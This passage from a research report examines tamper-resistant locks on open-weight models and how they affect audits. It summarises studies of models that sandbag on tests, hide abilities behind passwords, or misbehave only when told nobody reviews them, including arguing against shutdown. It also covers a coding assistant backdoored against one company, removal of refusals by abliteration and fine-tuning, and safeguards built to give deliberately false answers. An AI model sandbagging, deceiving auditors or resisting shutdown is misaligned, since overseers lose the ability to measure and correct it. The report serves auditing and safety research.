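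The two general locks affect gradients differently. SpecDef doesn't change the model's output for any prompt, so it also doesn't change how the output responds to small changes in the prompt. With DLR-Lock, anyone computing a gradient must work back through its long chains of layers. The gate in *Gradient Immunity*, a selective safeguard, blocks gradients from harmful examples, so it would also block a gradient-guided search for prompts that produce harmful answers until the inspector removed it. If the weights are encrypted, the inspector depends on the key holder, who could run any of the tests on request, perhaps inside a trusted execution environment (a part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter).

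### What questioning misses

The best evidence that inspectors need to modify models comes from Che and colleagues, who tested unlearning. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose a chosen kind of knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress knowledge of biology that could help with weapons. They kept eight snapshots from each method and added a published TAR model, making 65 models in total. They then tried 11 ways to recover the knowledge, five using only prompts and six tampering with the model's activations or weights.

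The results below are accuracies on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. They cover four of the methods, each represented by the model snapshot that best combined forgetting biology with keeping other abilities.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
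| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An inspector who could only question the model protected by representation rerouting would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best prompt attack raised the model's score by two points, but tampering restored it almost to its original level. Fine-tuning was especially effective and needed no more than 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by over 25 points.

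Fine-tuning also helps to estimate what an unknown prompt might bring out, so it is useful even when users can only prompt a model. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried prompt attacks that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 models. All 65 models descend from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the pattern may be weaker in other models.

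TAR was the exception, and its result shows how a safeguard can mislead an inspector. A score of 36% after tampering could mean that the model had lost the knowledge or that the safeguard was still hiding it. In the relearning test by Rosati and colleagues, a TAR model reached 60% after 66 steps, so an audit that stopped after 16 steps would probably have underestimated what an attacker could recover. TAR had also damaged the model, lowering its score for fluent conversation from 0.78 to 0.12 out of 1.

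Very few developers report testing their own open models by tampering with them. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of 16 widely used open-weight models and found that only OpenAI's, for gpt-oss, described such tests. Other developers may have run them without publishing the results. Still, if developers began to lock their models, outsiders would often be unable to run a test for which no published result exists.

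### Abilities hidden behind a password

When a model improves after fine-tuning, the training may have uncovered an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. To separate these explanations, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities they knew their models had. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, they trained models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. On programming tasks, for example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated a 1-billion-parameter one. The researchers then fine-tuned the models without using the password.

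For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. When the researchers built the password into a small model from the start of its training, recovering the hidden ability took only two to four times as much data.

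Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations came from a weaker model. The locked models improved but often stayed far below their real ability. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the model gave too few correct answers to learn from. Both results are a concern for inspecting very capable models, since inspectors may be unable to demonstrate a skill that exceeds their own.

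*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that sandbag, meaning that they perform below their real ability on a test. One team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, two of which sandbagged on some tests, and a second team tried to identify them. With 160 person-hours to question the models and read their activations, the second team classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. Probes worked better than questioning, but odd behavior in the honest models caused false alarms.

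The inspectors then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still misjudged three of the five models. One correct demonstration of a test question restored full performance in both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement did not prove concealment. This matters less if the aim is to measure what a model can do, because an ability that appears after one demonstration is a risk whether or not it was hidden.

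The demonstration had to come from the right test, because training on other tests did not reliably restore performance. Training the model not to refuse did not reliably restore it either. Taylor and colleagues caution that a password may be easier to defeat than other forms of concealment.

Neither group studied a model that both hid an ability and resisted fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that a developer who wanted to hide abilities from auditors might also use a self-destructing model. Their encouraging results therefore apply to models that an inspector can freely retrain.

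### Using the speed of learning as evidence

A model may also have tendencies that appear only in unusual circumstances. Almost any language model can flatter a user, so an inspector wants to know whether this one is inclined to. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested for such inclinations in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* by measuring how readily a model learns the behaviour.

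They fine-tuned a small set of extra weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but updated only a random fraction of those weights. Updating all of them teaches the behaviour to almost any model, and updating too few teaches nothing. In between, a model that already has the tendency should learn it more readily. The researchers measured this with the ratio

R = e(p) / e(1),

where e(p) is the strength of the behaviour after updating a fraction p of the extra weights, and e(1) is its strength after updating them all. If a model scores 40 out of 100 with partial training and 80 with full training, R is 0.5.

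Their first test used five pairs of models based on Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved only when told in its instructions that nobody would review its answers. Depending on the pair, it endorsed bad reasoning, left out safety warnings, stopped work early, argued against being shut down or recommended harmful quick fixes. The researchers tried ten prompting attacks, with 100 answers from each model per attack, and could not tell the misbehaving models from the normal ones. They then fine-tuned every model on 450 examples that never mentioned the lack of review. The misbehaving model learned faster in all five pairs, and for most behaviours the gap was widest when 3% to 10% of the weights could change.

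The method also worked on seven models from the AuditBench collection, which other researchers had built from Qwen3-14B and trained not to confess their hidden behaviours. Kane and colleagues used only 200 examples per model, on topics related to the hidden behaviour but not on the exact behaviour. But they chose models that showed their behaviours fairly clearly, which made the test easier.

The most realistic test involved a flaw that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes generates text claiming it has run computer code when it has no means of doing so. Ordinary test prompts did not reveal this, but a large automated search had found prompts that trigger it. With 5% of the extra weights free to change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

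An inspector still has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and the method does not reveal what triggers the behaviour. The method is promising but not yet dependable, because Kane and colleagues have not measured how often it gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

A lock would interfere with this method because it changes how fast a model learns. A locked model with a hidden tendency could learn more slowly than an unlocked model without one, so comparing the two would be misleading. The inspector would need a comparison model with the same lock but no hidden tendency. Comparing several behaviours within one locked model might still work if the lock slowed the learning of each equally, but Kane and colleagues tested only unlocked models.

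### Does DLR-Lock leave auditing intact?

Sakamoto and colleagues list the benefits of open weights as portability, inspection and auditing, reuse as a starting point, and fine-tuning. They write that DLR-Lock "constrains only the last". That is true for inspectors who question the model and largely true for those who read its activations. But the lock replaces the feed-forward part of every block, so what researchers have learned about individual units in those parts of the original model would no longer apply, and an inspector would have to study the new layers from scratch.

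The claim is weaker for gradients. The extra work of a training step takes 2.7 times as long as a forward pass in the original model and 6.7 times as long in the locked model, where the forward pass is also slower. Sakamoto and colleagues write that an attacker who computes gradients faces an "unavoidable cost", and an inspector who computes them would face it too.

The lock hinders audits that rely on fine-tuning because it makes the model harder to train on any data, including an auditor's examples. LoRA, which Kane and colleagues used in their audits, does not avoid this problem, because its gradients still have to pass back through the locked layers. When Sakamoto and colleagues trained a locked model with LoRA, none of the learning rates they tried brought it level with the unlocked one.

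The extra compute would be a nuisance for some audits and a serious obstacle for others. Fine-tuning on a single demonstration takes so little compute that even a hundredfold increase may be manageable. The experiments by Kane and colleagues took about 541 GPU-hours in total. Multiplying that by 6.4 and 109, the lower and upper ratios from the main DLR-Lock experiment, gives roughly 3,500 and 59,000 GPU-hours. This is only a rough illustration, because the ratios come from a different model and task. A government institute could provide that much compute more easily than a university group.

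More money would not make a failed test easier to interpret. Locked models stopped improving at a lower level of performance than unlocked ones, so an inspector who failed to bring out an ability could not tell whether the model lacked it or the lock had blocked it. SpecDef makes this worse. In a small test by Rosati and colleagues, it often reduced the highest usable learning rate by a factor of 10,000 to a million, even for training methods designed to cope with high curvature. Fine-tuning a full-sized locked model at ordinary learning rates made it collapse, and an inspector cannot tell from a collapsed model what it could do before.

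An inspector with enough computing power could train a new, ordinary model to imitate a DLR-locked one, using whatever text the inspector had, and audit the copy. A behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances might not carry over to the copy, so a clean result would be weaker evidence about the model that people are actually using. An honest developer can avoid this problem by giving the inspector the unlocked original. If the developer refuses, the inspector needs a legal power to demand it.

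Selective safeguards allow this kind of audit on most subjects but resist fine-tuning on the one that worries inspectors most. A biosecurity auditor, for example, would struggle to measure how much a TAR model knows about viruses, though they could still retrain it on an unrelated subject such as poetry.

### Safeguards that give false answers

Inspectors who change a model can still be misled by it. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained open models to give wrong answers to people who strip out their refusals. The refusals can still be removed, but the altered model then tends to produce fluent, confident instructions with an error serious enough to make the procedure fail.

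The training program simulates abliteration, which strips out a model's refusals, and rewards the altered model for false answers while keeping the unaltered model close to its usual behaviour. In a harmless trial, Russinovich used the same approach to teach Qwen3-14B to produce a marker phrase, which appeared in 0.55% of responses before abliteration and 99.98% afterwards.

Russinovich then tested the safeguard on eight models with dangerous requests about chemistry and biology. Seven met the success criteria. After abliteration, 51% to 90% of their answers contained a fatal error, compared with 2% to 45% for the same models without the safeguard. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, but checks by a human expert suggested that the real improvement was about half as large.

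An honest auditor could underestimate or overestimate the model. Removing refusals is a natural way to find out what a model knows. If experts then checked the answers and found them wrong, they might conclude that the model was incompetent. If the auditor used a standard scoring program, the false answers would often score as well as true ones, and the auditor would overestimate how useful the altered model was to an attacker. On one benchmark, Russinovich inserted errors into 24 high-scoring answers, and none lost credit.

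An auditor who uses several methods would see the contradiction, and should be suspicious of a model that does well on multiple-choice questions but writes useless answers after being edited. The safeguard leaves the model's knowledge in place, so scores on the multiple-choice WMDP questions did not fall. It also stays inactive when someone gets past the refusals with a prompt. When this was tested on Qwen3-14B, 18.6% of the protected model's answers had fatal errors, about the same as the original model's 20.0%.

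Reading activations can also help. Given one flawed and one sound answer from the altered Qwen3-14B, a linear probe ranked them correctly about 97% of the time, versus at most 66% for the unprotected model. The probe needs labelled examples, which an auditor with expert help could supply. Fine-tuning is less useful. After 3,000 steps on correct, harmless material, the altered model still got only 16% of the critical details right, compared with 52% for an altered model that never had the safeguard.

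The simplest remedy is for the developer to disclose the safeguard, so that auditors can plan for it. Russinovich has not released any of the protected models and says a release would need a notice in the model's documentation and some signal of the model's origin. The main concern is for ordinary users, who might download an altered copy without knowing its history and trust its answers. Some false answers could also be more dangerous than the true ones. In one check, this was possible for 6.9% of the protected models' answers, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from unprotected models.

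### What provenance tests can still establish

Inspectors can often find out where a model came from even when they can't tell what it can do. The simplest test uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. If two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical, so a user can confirm that a downloaded model is the one an auditor examined. The test also works on locked and encrypted files. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the test can't link a model to modified versions of it.

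Heritage tests can make that connection by comparing two models' weights and estimating whether their developers trained them independently. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have used such comparisons to reconstruct family trees of models. The tests should still work on many locked models, because DLR-Lock leaves the attention parts, which combine information from different words, unchanged, and SpecDef usually alters only a few layers. Encrypted weights rule out such comparisons, though a newer method that uses a model's answers might help.

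If an inspector can identify a locked model's parent, and the parent is public and unlocked, fine-tuning the parent can show which abilities the locked model probably inherited, but not what the locked model's maker added. Heritage tests, which try to identify a model's parent, have trouble with models that combine several parents and with models trained to imitate another model's answers. Mapping the parentage of all the models on a site such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

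A watermark is an unusual behaviour or a faint pattern in the weights that the developer plants in advance. It can identify a model without a copy of the original for comparison. According to Casper and colleagues, common changes such as compression, fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks undetectable, so a missing watermark proves little about a model's origin. Anyone relying on a detected watermark as evidence also needs to know the rate of false alarms.

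An inspector could learn more about a model's contents from a proof of training. The developer would publish a cryptographic proof that training followed certain rules, such as leaving out a category of dangerous data, without revealing the data. For a locked model, this could partly replace the fine-tuning test that the lock obstructs. But producing such proofs for models with billions of parameters still takes far too much computation, and the developer has to cooperate. None of the 16 technical reports that Casper and colleagues examined mentions any provenance method, so inspectors of those models would have to start with tests that need no help from the developer, such as hashes and comparisons of weights.

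## When a lock protects a harmful model

Anyone who can lock a safe model can also lock a harmful one. A lock strong enough to stop criminals from removing a model's safeguards may also stop researchers from adding them. The case for treating locks as dangerous rests on five premises:

1. Locks work as well on harmful models as on safe ones.
2. People who make harmful models can obtain a lock and afford to use it.
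3. Some of the people who would examine or repair those models need to fine-tune them.
4. The lock makes this too expensive for them.
5. The makers gain enough to go to the trouble.

The argument is strong for a widely trusted model with a hidden fault, but weak for most of the harmful models now in circulation, because their makers openly advertise what the models do.

### Locking works the same way on any model

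General locks work the same way on safe and harmful models. Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a version of Stable Diffusion that had already been trained, using another method, not to generate nudity. Fine-tuning brought nudity back in about 119 of 205 test images without SpecDef and in none with it. The lock protected a safeguard in this test, but SpecDef would rescale the same matrices in the same way if someone had first trained the model to produce sexual images.

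A selective safeguard blocks only what its developer chooses to block. Henderson and colleagues accepted this when they introduced self-destructing models, writing that "it is up to the model creator to determine those values". Huang and colleagues designed a gate that blocks the gradient from whatever examples the developer lists as prohibited. A malicious developer could list refusals instead of harmful answers, which might make the model harder to repair while leaving it open to further harmful training. Huang and colleagues tested the gate only on harmful examples, so nobody knows how well this would work. The developer would also have to stop people from removing the gate.

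### Two routes to a locked harmful model

The simpler route is to modify an ordinary open model and then lock the result. This needs nobody's permission, and only the maker has the unlocked version.

The other route starts with a model that its developer has already locked. The lock has a key, a secret that reopens the model for authorised changes. A dishonest customer or a thief, for example, could use the key to fine-tune the model for harm, then publish the result with the lock still in place. Inspectors are better off in this case because the original developer may be able to reopen the harmful variant for them.

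With DLR-Lock, a harmful variant can keep the lock even if its maker has no key. The lock consists of long chains of thin layers, and ordinary fine-tuning changes the numbers in those chains without shortening them. If an attacker spends the extra resources to fine-tune a locked model, the resulting harmful model therefore still takes everyone else extra resources to fine-tune. The developer's unlocked original would be of limited use to inspectors because it lacks the attacker's changes.

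### What locking would cost the maker

Locks are easy to obtain, since SpecDef needs no training run and Sakamoto and colleagues have published the code for DLR-Lock. But locks suit neither of the forms in which harmful models usually circulate.

Harmful language models mostly circulate as compressed copies, which store each weight with fewer digits so the model can run on a cheaper computer. 10a Labs counted more than twice as many compressed copies of uncensored models as originals. Rosati and colleagues found that simple compression immediately breaks a model locked with SpecDef, because the rescaled numbers cover too wide a range. Locking every layer of a small model also increased it from 360 million weights to 876 million. The maker of a harmful model would therefore lose many potential users by locking it with SpecDef.

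Harmful image models often circulate as small LoRA files. SpecDef and DLR-Lock apply to whole layers, so to use either lock, the maker would have to merge the LoRA weights into the base model and publish a much larger file.

One form of protection does work on the small files themselves. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, set out to prevent merging, which combines several models by adding up their changes to a shared base. Merging usually weakens each set of changes. Averaging two sets, for example, halves the strength of both. The researchers therefore trained each set to work at full strength and fail at any other, by minimising

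error at full strength − λ × error at a randomly chosen other strength,

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. On eight image-recognition tasks, the protected sets averaged 88.1% accuracy when used alone, the same as unprotected ones. Merging one protected set with seven unprotected ones by simple addition gave an average accuracy of 23.1%, compared with 48.3% when all eight were unprotected.

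A lock could stop someone from diluting a harmful LoRA file by merging it with a safer one. But anyone who wants the harmless base model can leave the file out.

### What the maker gains against each opponent

Someone who runs a harmful model privately gains almost nothing from locking it, because nobody else is inspecting it anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that open weights allow malicious use without oversight.

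A hosting platform can delete a locked model because deleting a file doesn't require fine-tuning it. Wang and colleagues identified harmful image models from the makers' own descriptions, and a platform could do the same. A lock might help a maker who passes off a harmful model as harmless, but only if the platform would otherwise have fine-tuned the model to check it. Fine-tuning every upload would be expensive even without locks.

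A lock does little to stop police who seize a model from running it and recording what it produces. They can also compare the file's hash with that of a known harmful model. The lock would matter mainly if the case depended on an ability that the owner denied and that ordinary prompts did not reveal.

Researchers who want to study or repair the model lose more from a lock. *Deep Ignorance* quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, which further fine-tuning can undo. Many harmful variants are therefore easy to repair, and a lock would make that harder. This loss is limited, though, because people who want a deepfake generator will not install a repaired one. Repair matters most when a model has honest users who don't want the harmful behaviour.

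Some repairs also require no training. For example, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a patch that strengthens a fine-tuned model's refusals by adjusting the model along an internal direction associated with refusing. A lock that only obstructs training might not prevent this. The researchers tested the patch on a fixed set of harmful prompts, not against attackers who adapt to it.

A supplier gains most from locking a harmful model when other people trust that model. Suppose a coding assistant writes sound code for everyone except one company, for which it inserts security holes. A buyer could question it for weeks without finding the trigger. The speed-of-learning test by Kane and colleagues might expose the tendency, but a lock distorts the result.

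The buyer could try methods that need no retraining. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent reads the fine-tuning data, questions both the original and the fine-tuned model, and rates the risk, but a dishonest supplier would not hand over the data. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares the two models' weights directly and needs no other information. A supplier could evade this method by reordering the model's internal units, but the unusually large difference between the models would then show that something was wrong.

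DLR-Lock would make the comparison harder still, because it replaces the feed-forward weights. The buyer would notice the replacement, but an honest supplier's lock would look the same. If reputable companies routinely lock their models, a lock will no longer arouse suspicion, just as the legitimate use of packers (programs that compress or scramble software) makes packed malware less suspicious. A large customer can refuse to buy unless it sees an unlocked copy, but someone who downloads a free model has no such bargaining power.

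### Who pays more, the attacker or the inspector?

The locking factor describes the resources needed to adapt a model once. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can share the work, since one of them can unlock the model and give it to the rest. Inspectors of many different models can't share the work this way because they have to unlock each model separately.

The following numbers are invented. Inspecting a model by fine-tuning takes 5 GPU-hours, the locking factor is 16, and 1,000 harmful variants each have a separate lock. Another 1,000 attackers want to fine-tune a single popular locked model, which would take each of them 5 GPU-hours once it is unlocked. Completely removing any one lock takes 1,000 GPU-hours.

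| Who | Method | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Fine-tune 1,000 variants that have no locks | 1,000 × 5 | 5,000 |
| Inspectors | Fine-tune 1,000 locked variants | 1,000 × 5 × 16 | 80,000 |
| Inspectors | Unlock every variant first | 1,000 × (1,000 + 5) | 1,005,000 |
| Attackers | Unlock the popular model once and share it | 1,000 + (1,000 × 5) | 6,000 |

The attackers use an average of 6 GPU-hours each, barely more than they would without the lock, while the inspectors use 80 GPU-hours per model.

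Unlocking is worthwhile only for people who will fine-tune the same model often enough. Each fine-tuning run takes 5 GPU-hours on an unlocked copy instead of 80 on a locked one, a saving of 75. If unlocking takes U GPU-hours, the savings make up for it after U/75 runs, or 14 runs if U is 1,000. Attackers would soon reach that number with a popular model, whereas an inspector might examine each variant only once.

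The result depends heavily on U. If removing a lock took only 30 GPU-hours, the inspectors would unlock every variant and use 35,000 GPU-hours in total. The basic version of SpecDef takes even less computation to remove. Rosati and colleagues point out that anyone who finds a rescaled matrix and its compensating partner can combine the two. In the earlier two-by-two example, multiplying them gives back the original matrix. This version would therefore be almost useless for hiding a model from an expert, though Rosati and colleagues think somebody could disguise it better.

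Inspectors can also choose to examine only the 50 most downloaded variants, which would take 4,000 GPU-hours even with the locks. If all 1,000 variants had inherited the same lock from one parent, and a single unlocking method worked on all of them, the inspectors' total would fall to 6,000 GPU-hours, the same as the attackers'. Inspectors are worst off when many models are locked separately and any of them might matter.

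### A weak lock is also a weak shield

Defenders of lock research can reply that a lock which experts can reverse at moderate cost will not protect a harmful model for long. The limit theorem of Rosati and colleagues supports them because it applies whatever the model has learned. Recent tests of selective safeguards also support them. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) introduced BECON, which trains a model so that harmful examples produce very small gradients. The protected model gave harmful answers to 1% of malicious prompts after five passes through a set of harmful training data, and to 52.5% after 100 passes, close to the 54.9% for TAR. The researchers conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

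If someone adapted BECON to protect a harmful model, a patient repairer could probably break the protection gradually in the same way. Repairers could also reuse the attacks that Li and colleagues used against other safeguards.

This reply is right about today's locks, but as a defense of them it depends on their being poor safeguards. It also depends on inspectors trying as hard as attackers. An attacker usually knows that a locked model contains something worth having, while an inspector has to work on the lock before knowing whether there is anything to find, and may give up when an attacker would continue. A lock that fails to stop a determined criminal could still deter a university group with 200 models to check.

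The danger also grows as research makes locks harder to reverse. A lock that even a government could not reverse would protect a harmful model from correction as well as it would protect a safe model from tampering.

### Why filtering largely avoids the problem

Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning a skill, so nobody can use it to protect a harmful one. A filtered model is also no harder to inspect or repair than an unfiltered model.

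The maker of a harmful variant could not easily filter the training data, because most variants start from a model that has already been trained. A developer with enough money to train a model from scratch could leave out material that teaches caution or honesty, but repairers could teach the model what it had missed, just as attackers can teach a filtered model about viruses.

Filtering is also a relatively good safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*'s update on technical safeguards (2025) notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, and that filtering appears to prevent misuse more robustly. For specialised subjects such as virology, a developer can therefore get much of the benefit of a lock without giving makers of harmful models a new tool. The dilemma remains for abilities that filtering handles badly, such as making sexual deepfakes.

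### Evidence of misuse so far

The papers that introduced these locks do not document anyone locking a harmful model in practice, and neither do the counts of harmful variants by Wang and colleagues, 10a Labs, and Cui and colleagues. The counts are weak evidence that it has not happened, because the researchers relied mainly on keywords, descriptions and forum posts, which would not reveal a lock. The first makers to lock a harmful model may do so mainly to stop rivals from building on their work, rather than to avoid inspection. Some makers already try to trace unauthorised copies of their models.

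The researchers who develop these protections have paid little attention to the risk that they could protect a harmful model. Henderson and colleagues listed four concerns about self-destructing models: biased choices about what to block, the hazards of collecting harmful data, overconfidence, and the small scale of their experiments. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) says in its impact statement that limiting unauthorised fine-tuning may help developers manage economic and safety risks, and the statement mentions no drawbacks. Rosati and colleagues use their impact statement to explain why impossibility results are valuable.

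*Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced another selective safeguard, includes a checklist question about how the researchers will prevent misuse of any high-risk models or data they release. They marked it as not applicable, explaining, "This paper is about constructing safe guards!"

Jang and colleagues come closest to raising the problem. They warn that people may misuse any protection mechanism, but their example is disrupting other people's attempts to merge models, not hiding a harmful model. They recommend labelling protected files clearly, which a malicious maker would have no reason to do. *Safety Direction Adapter* and *Watch the Weights* discuss the dual use of their own tools, but focus on the risk that someone could use those tools to weaken a model's safeguards.

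Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that some governance tools are dual-use. Their example is hardware for monitoring the training of large models, which could also be used to spy on legitimate users. They list modification-resistant models among the security problems researchers should work on. Developers of locks already estimate the resources an attacker would need to get past them, and they could publish the same estimate for an auditor without a key.

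## Releasing locked models in stages and to vetted users

A lock matters only once someone other than the developer has the model's weights. While the weights stay on the developer's own servers, it can refuse to run any fine-tuning it objects to. Releasing the model in stages gives the developer time to find out what the model can do, and how well the lock holds, before others get the weights.

### From internal use to open weights

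*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The table below adapts them to locked models. It adds hosted fine-tuning, where customers retrain a model that stays on the developer's servers, and partly protected downloads, where the developer holds back a small part of the model.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop or reverse |
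|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | All use | Everything |
| Named partners | Use of the model on agreed terms | What each partner does | Can end a partner's access |
| Public interface | Answers to their prompts | Prompts and answers | Can close accounts, add filters or restore an earlier version |
| Hosted fine-tuning | An altered model that they cannot download | Training data, prompts and answers | Can reject the data or delete the altered model |
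| Gated download | All the weights, after accepting a licence | Who downloaded the file | Can refuse new requests, but cannot retrieve copies |
| Partly protected download | Most of the weights | Use of the missing part, if it runs on the developer's servers | Can switch off the missing part, unless somebody has rebuilt it |
| Open weights | All the weights | Roughly how many people downloaded the official copy | Can take down the official copy |

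A developer loses most of its control over a model when it moves from hosted fine-tuning to a gated download. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that hosted fine-tuning offers most of the benefits of openness while leaving the provider in control. Thinking Machines, an AI company led by Mira Murati, has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker. But the point about control is sound, and it suggests a use for locks. A developer could publish locked weights for people who only want to run the model, and offer hosted fine-tuning of the unlocked original to people who want to adapt it. This would not suit a hospital that wants open weights so that its records stay on its own premises.

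Developers can also use hosted fine-tuning as a trial before releasing a model's weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer running such a trial will usually not want to restrict the training data, because the aim is to see how people would misuse the model if they had the weights. They expect malicious users to have little reason to disguise their activity. That seems optimistic, because someone planning a serious crime can wait a few weeks for the weights and then work unobserved. The trial will therefore probably reveal more about careless and opportunistic misuse than about planned attacks.

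Publishers on Hugging Face can gate a model's download by requiring people to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions, and can approve requests automatically or one at a time. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 evaluation of the risks and benefits, uses "open-source" only for downloads without such a gate. Licences for gated models are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

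A hosting platform has more power over the people who upload models than over those who download them. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which followed a workshop with GitHub in April 2024, notes that enforcement depends on user accounts and that platforms cannot monitor a model running on somebody's own computer. It suggests that platforms could review the documentation of certain models before accepting them, but warns that this would slow developers who publish frequent updates and might turn a neutral host into a publisher. A platform could use the same review to ask whether a model is locked and who can supply an unlocked copy. A malicious uploader could lie, but that would give the platform a simple reason to delete the model.

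In one kind of partly protected download, some of the model's layers stay on the developer's server. The user's computer has to contact the server for every token it generates, which makes the model slow. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts, and that nobody knows how much harder this becomes as the model and the hidden part get larger.

### Staged releases since 2019

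OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published the smallest version immediately and two larger ones in May and August, while several universities studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. One group, at the Middlebury Institute in California, showed that fine-tuning could make the model write extremist propaganda. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published a replica. The delay gave researchers about six months before the public could download a model of that size.

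Meta's restrictions on access to LLaMA lasted only about a week. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and then somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan. That one leak let people who had never applied download the weights, however carefully Meta had vetted the applicants.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept the weights private. It had reported that the model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could secure their software. Thinking Machines compares this to responsible disclosure, the practice of privately telling a software maker about a flaw so that it can prepare a fix before the public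 finds out. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence and judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in discovering them was unclear.

Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use on 9 June. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic can tighten those safeguards at any time because they run on its own servers, but it would lose that control if it published the weights.

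A head start is only useful if defenders can act on it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. A developer planning to publish weights after a similar period of restricted access should therefore check how many flaws defenders have repaired as well as how many they have found.

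### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is the best-documented case of a developer attacking its own model before publishing the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect specialist data, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

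They first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained it further in two subjects:

- For biology, they taught it to search the web and gave it specialist questions, along with laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors for it to find.
- For cybersecurity, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

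The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On written questions about creating biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The company had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, the two models performed about equally well.

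The hacking training achieved little. The model still scored below o3 on every test, and without hints it failed every exercise that simulated an attack on a whole network. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which training on hacking puzzles did not correct.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either subject. The company also found that on most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. If anything, this comparison overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to the other models, because Wallace and colleagues had not given them the same training.

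The worst-case estimate is less certain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small datasets and basic tools, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. The estimate also becomes less reliable each year, because the same budget buys more computing and better training methods.

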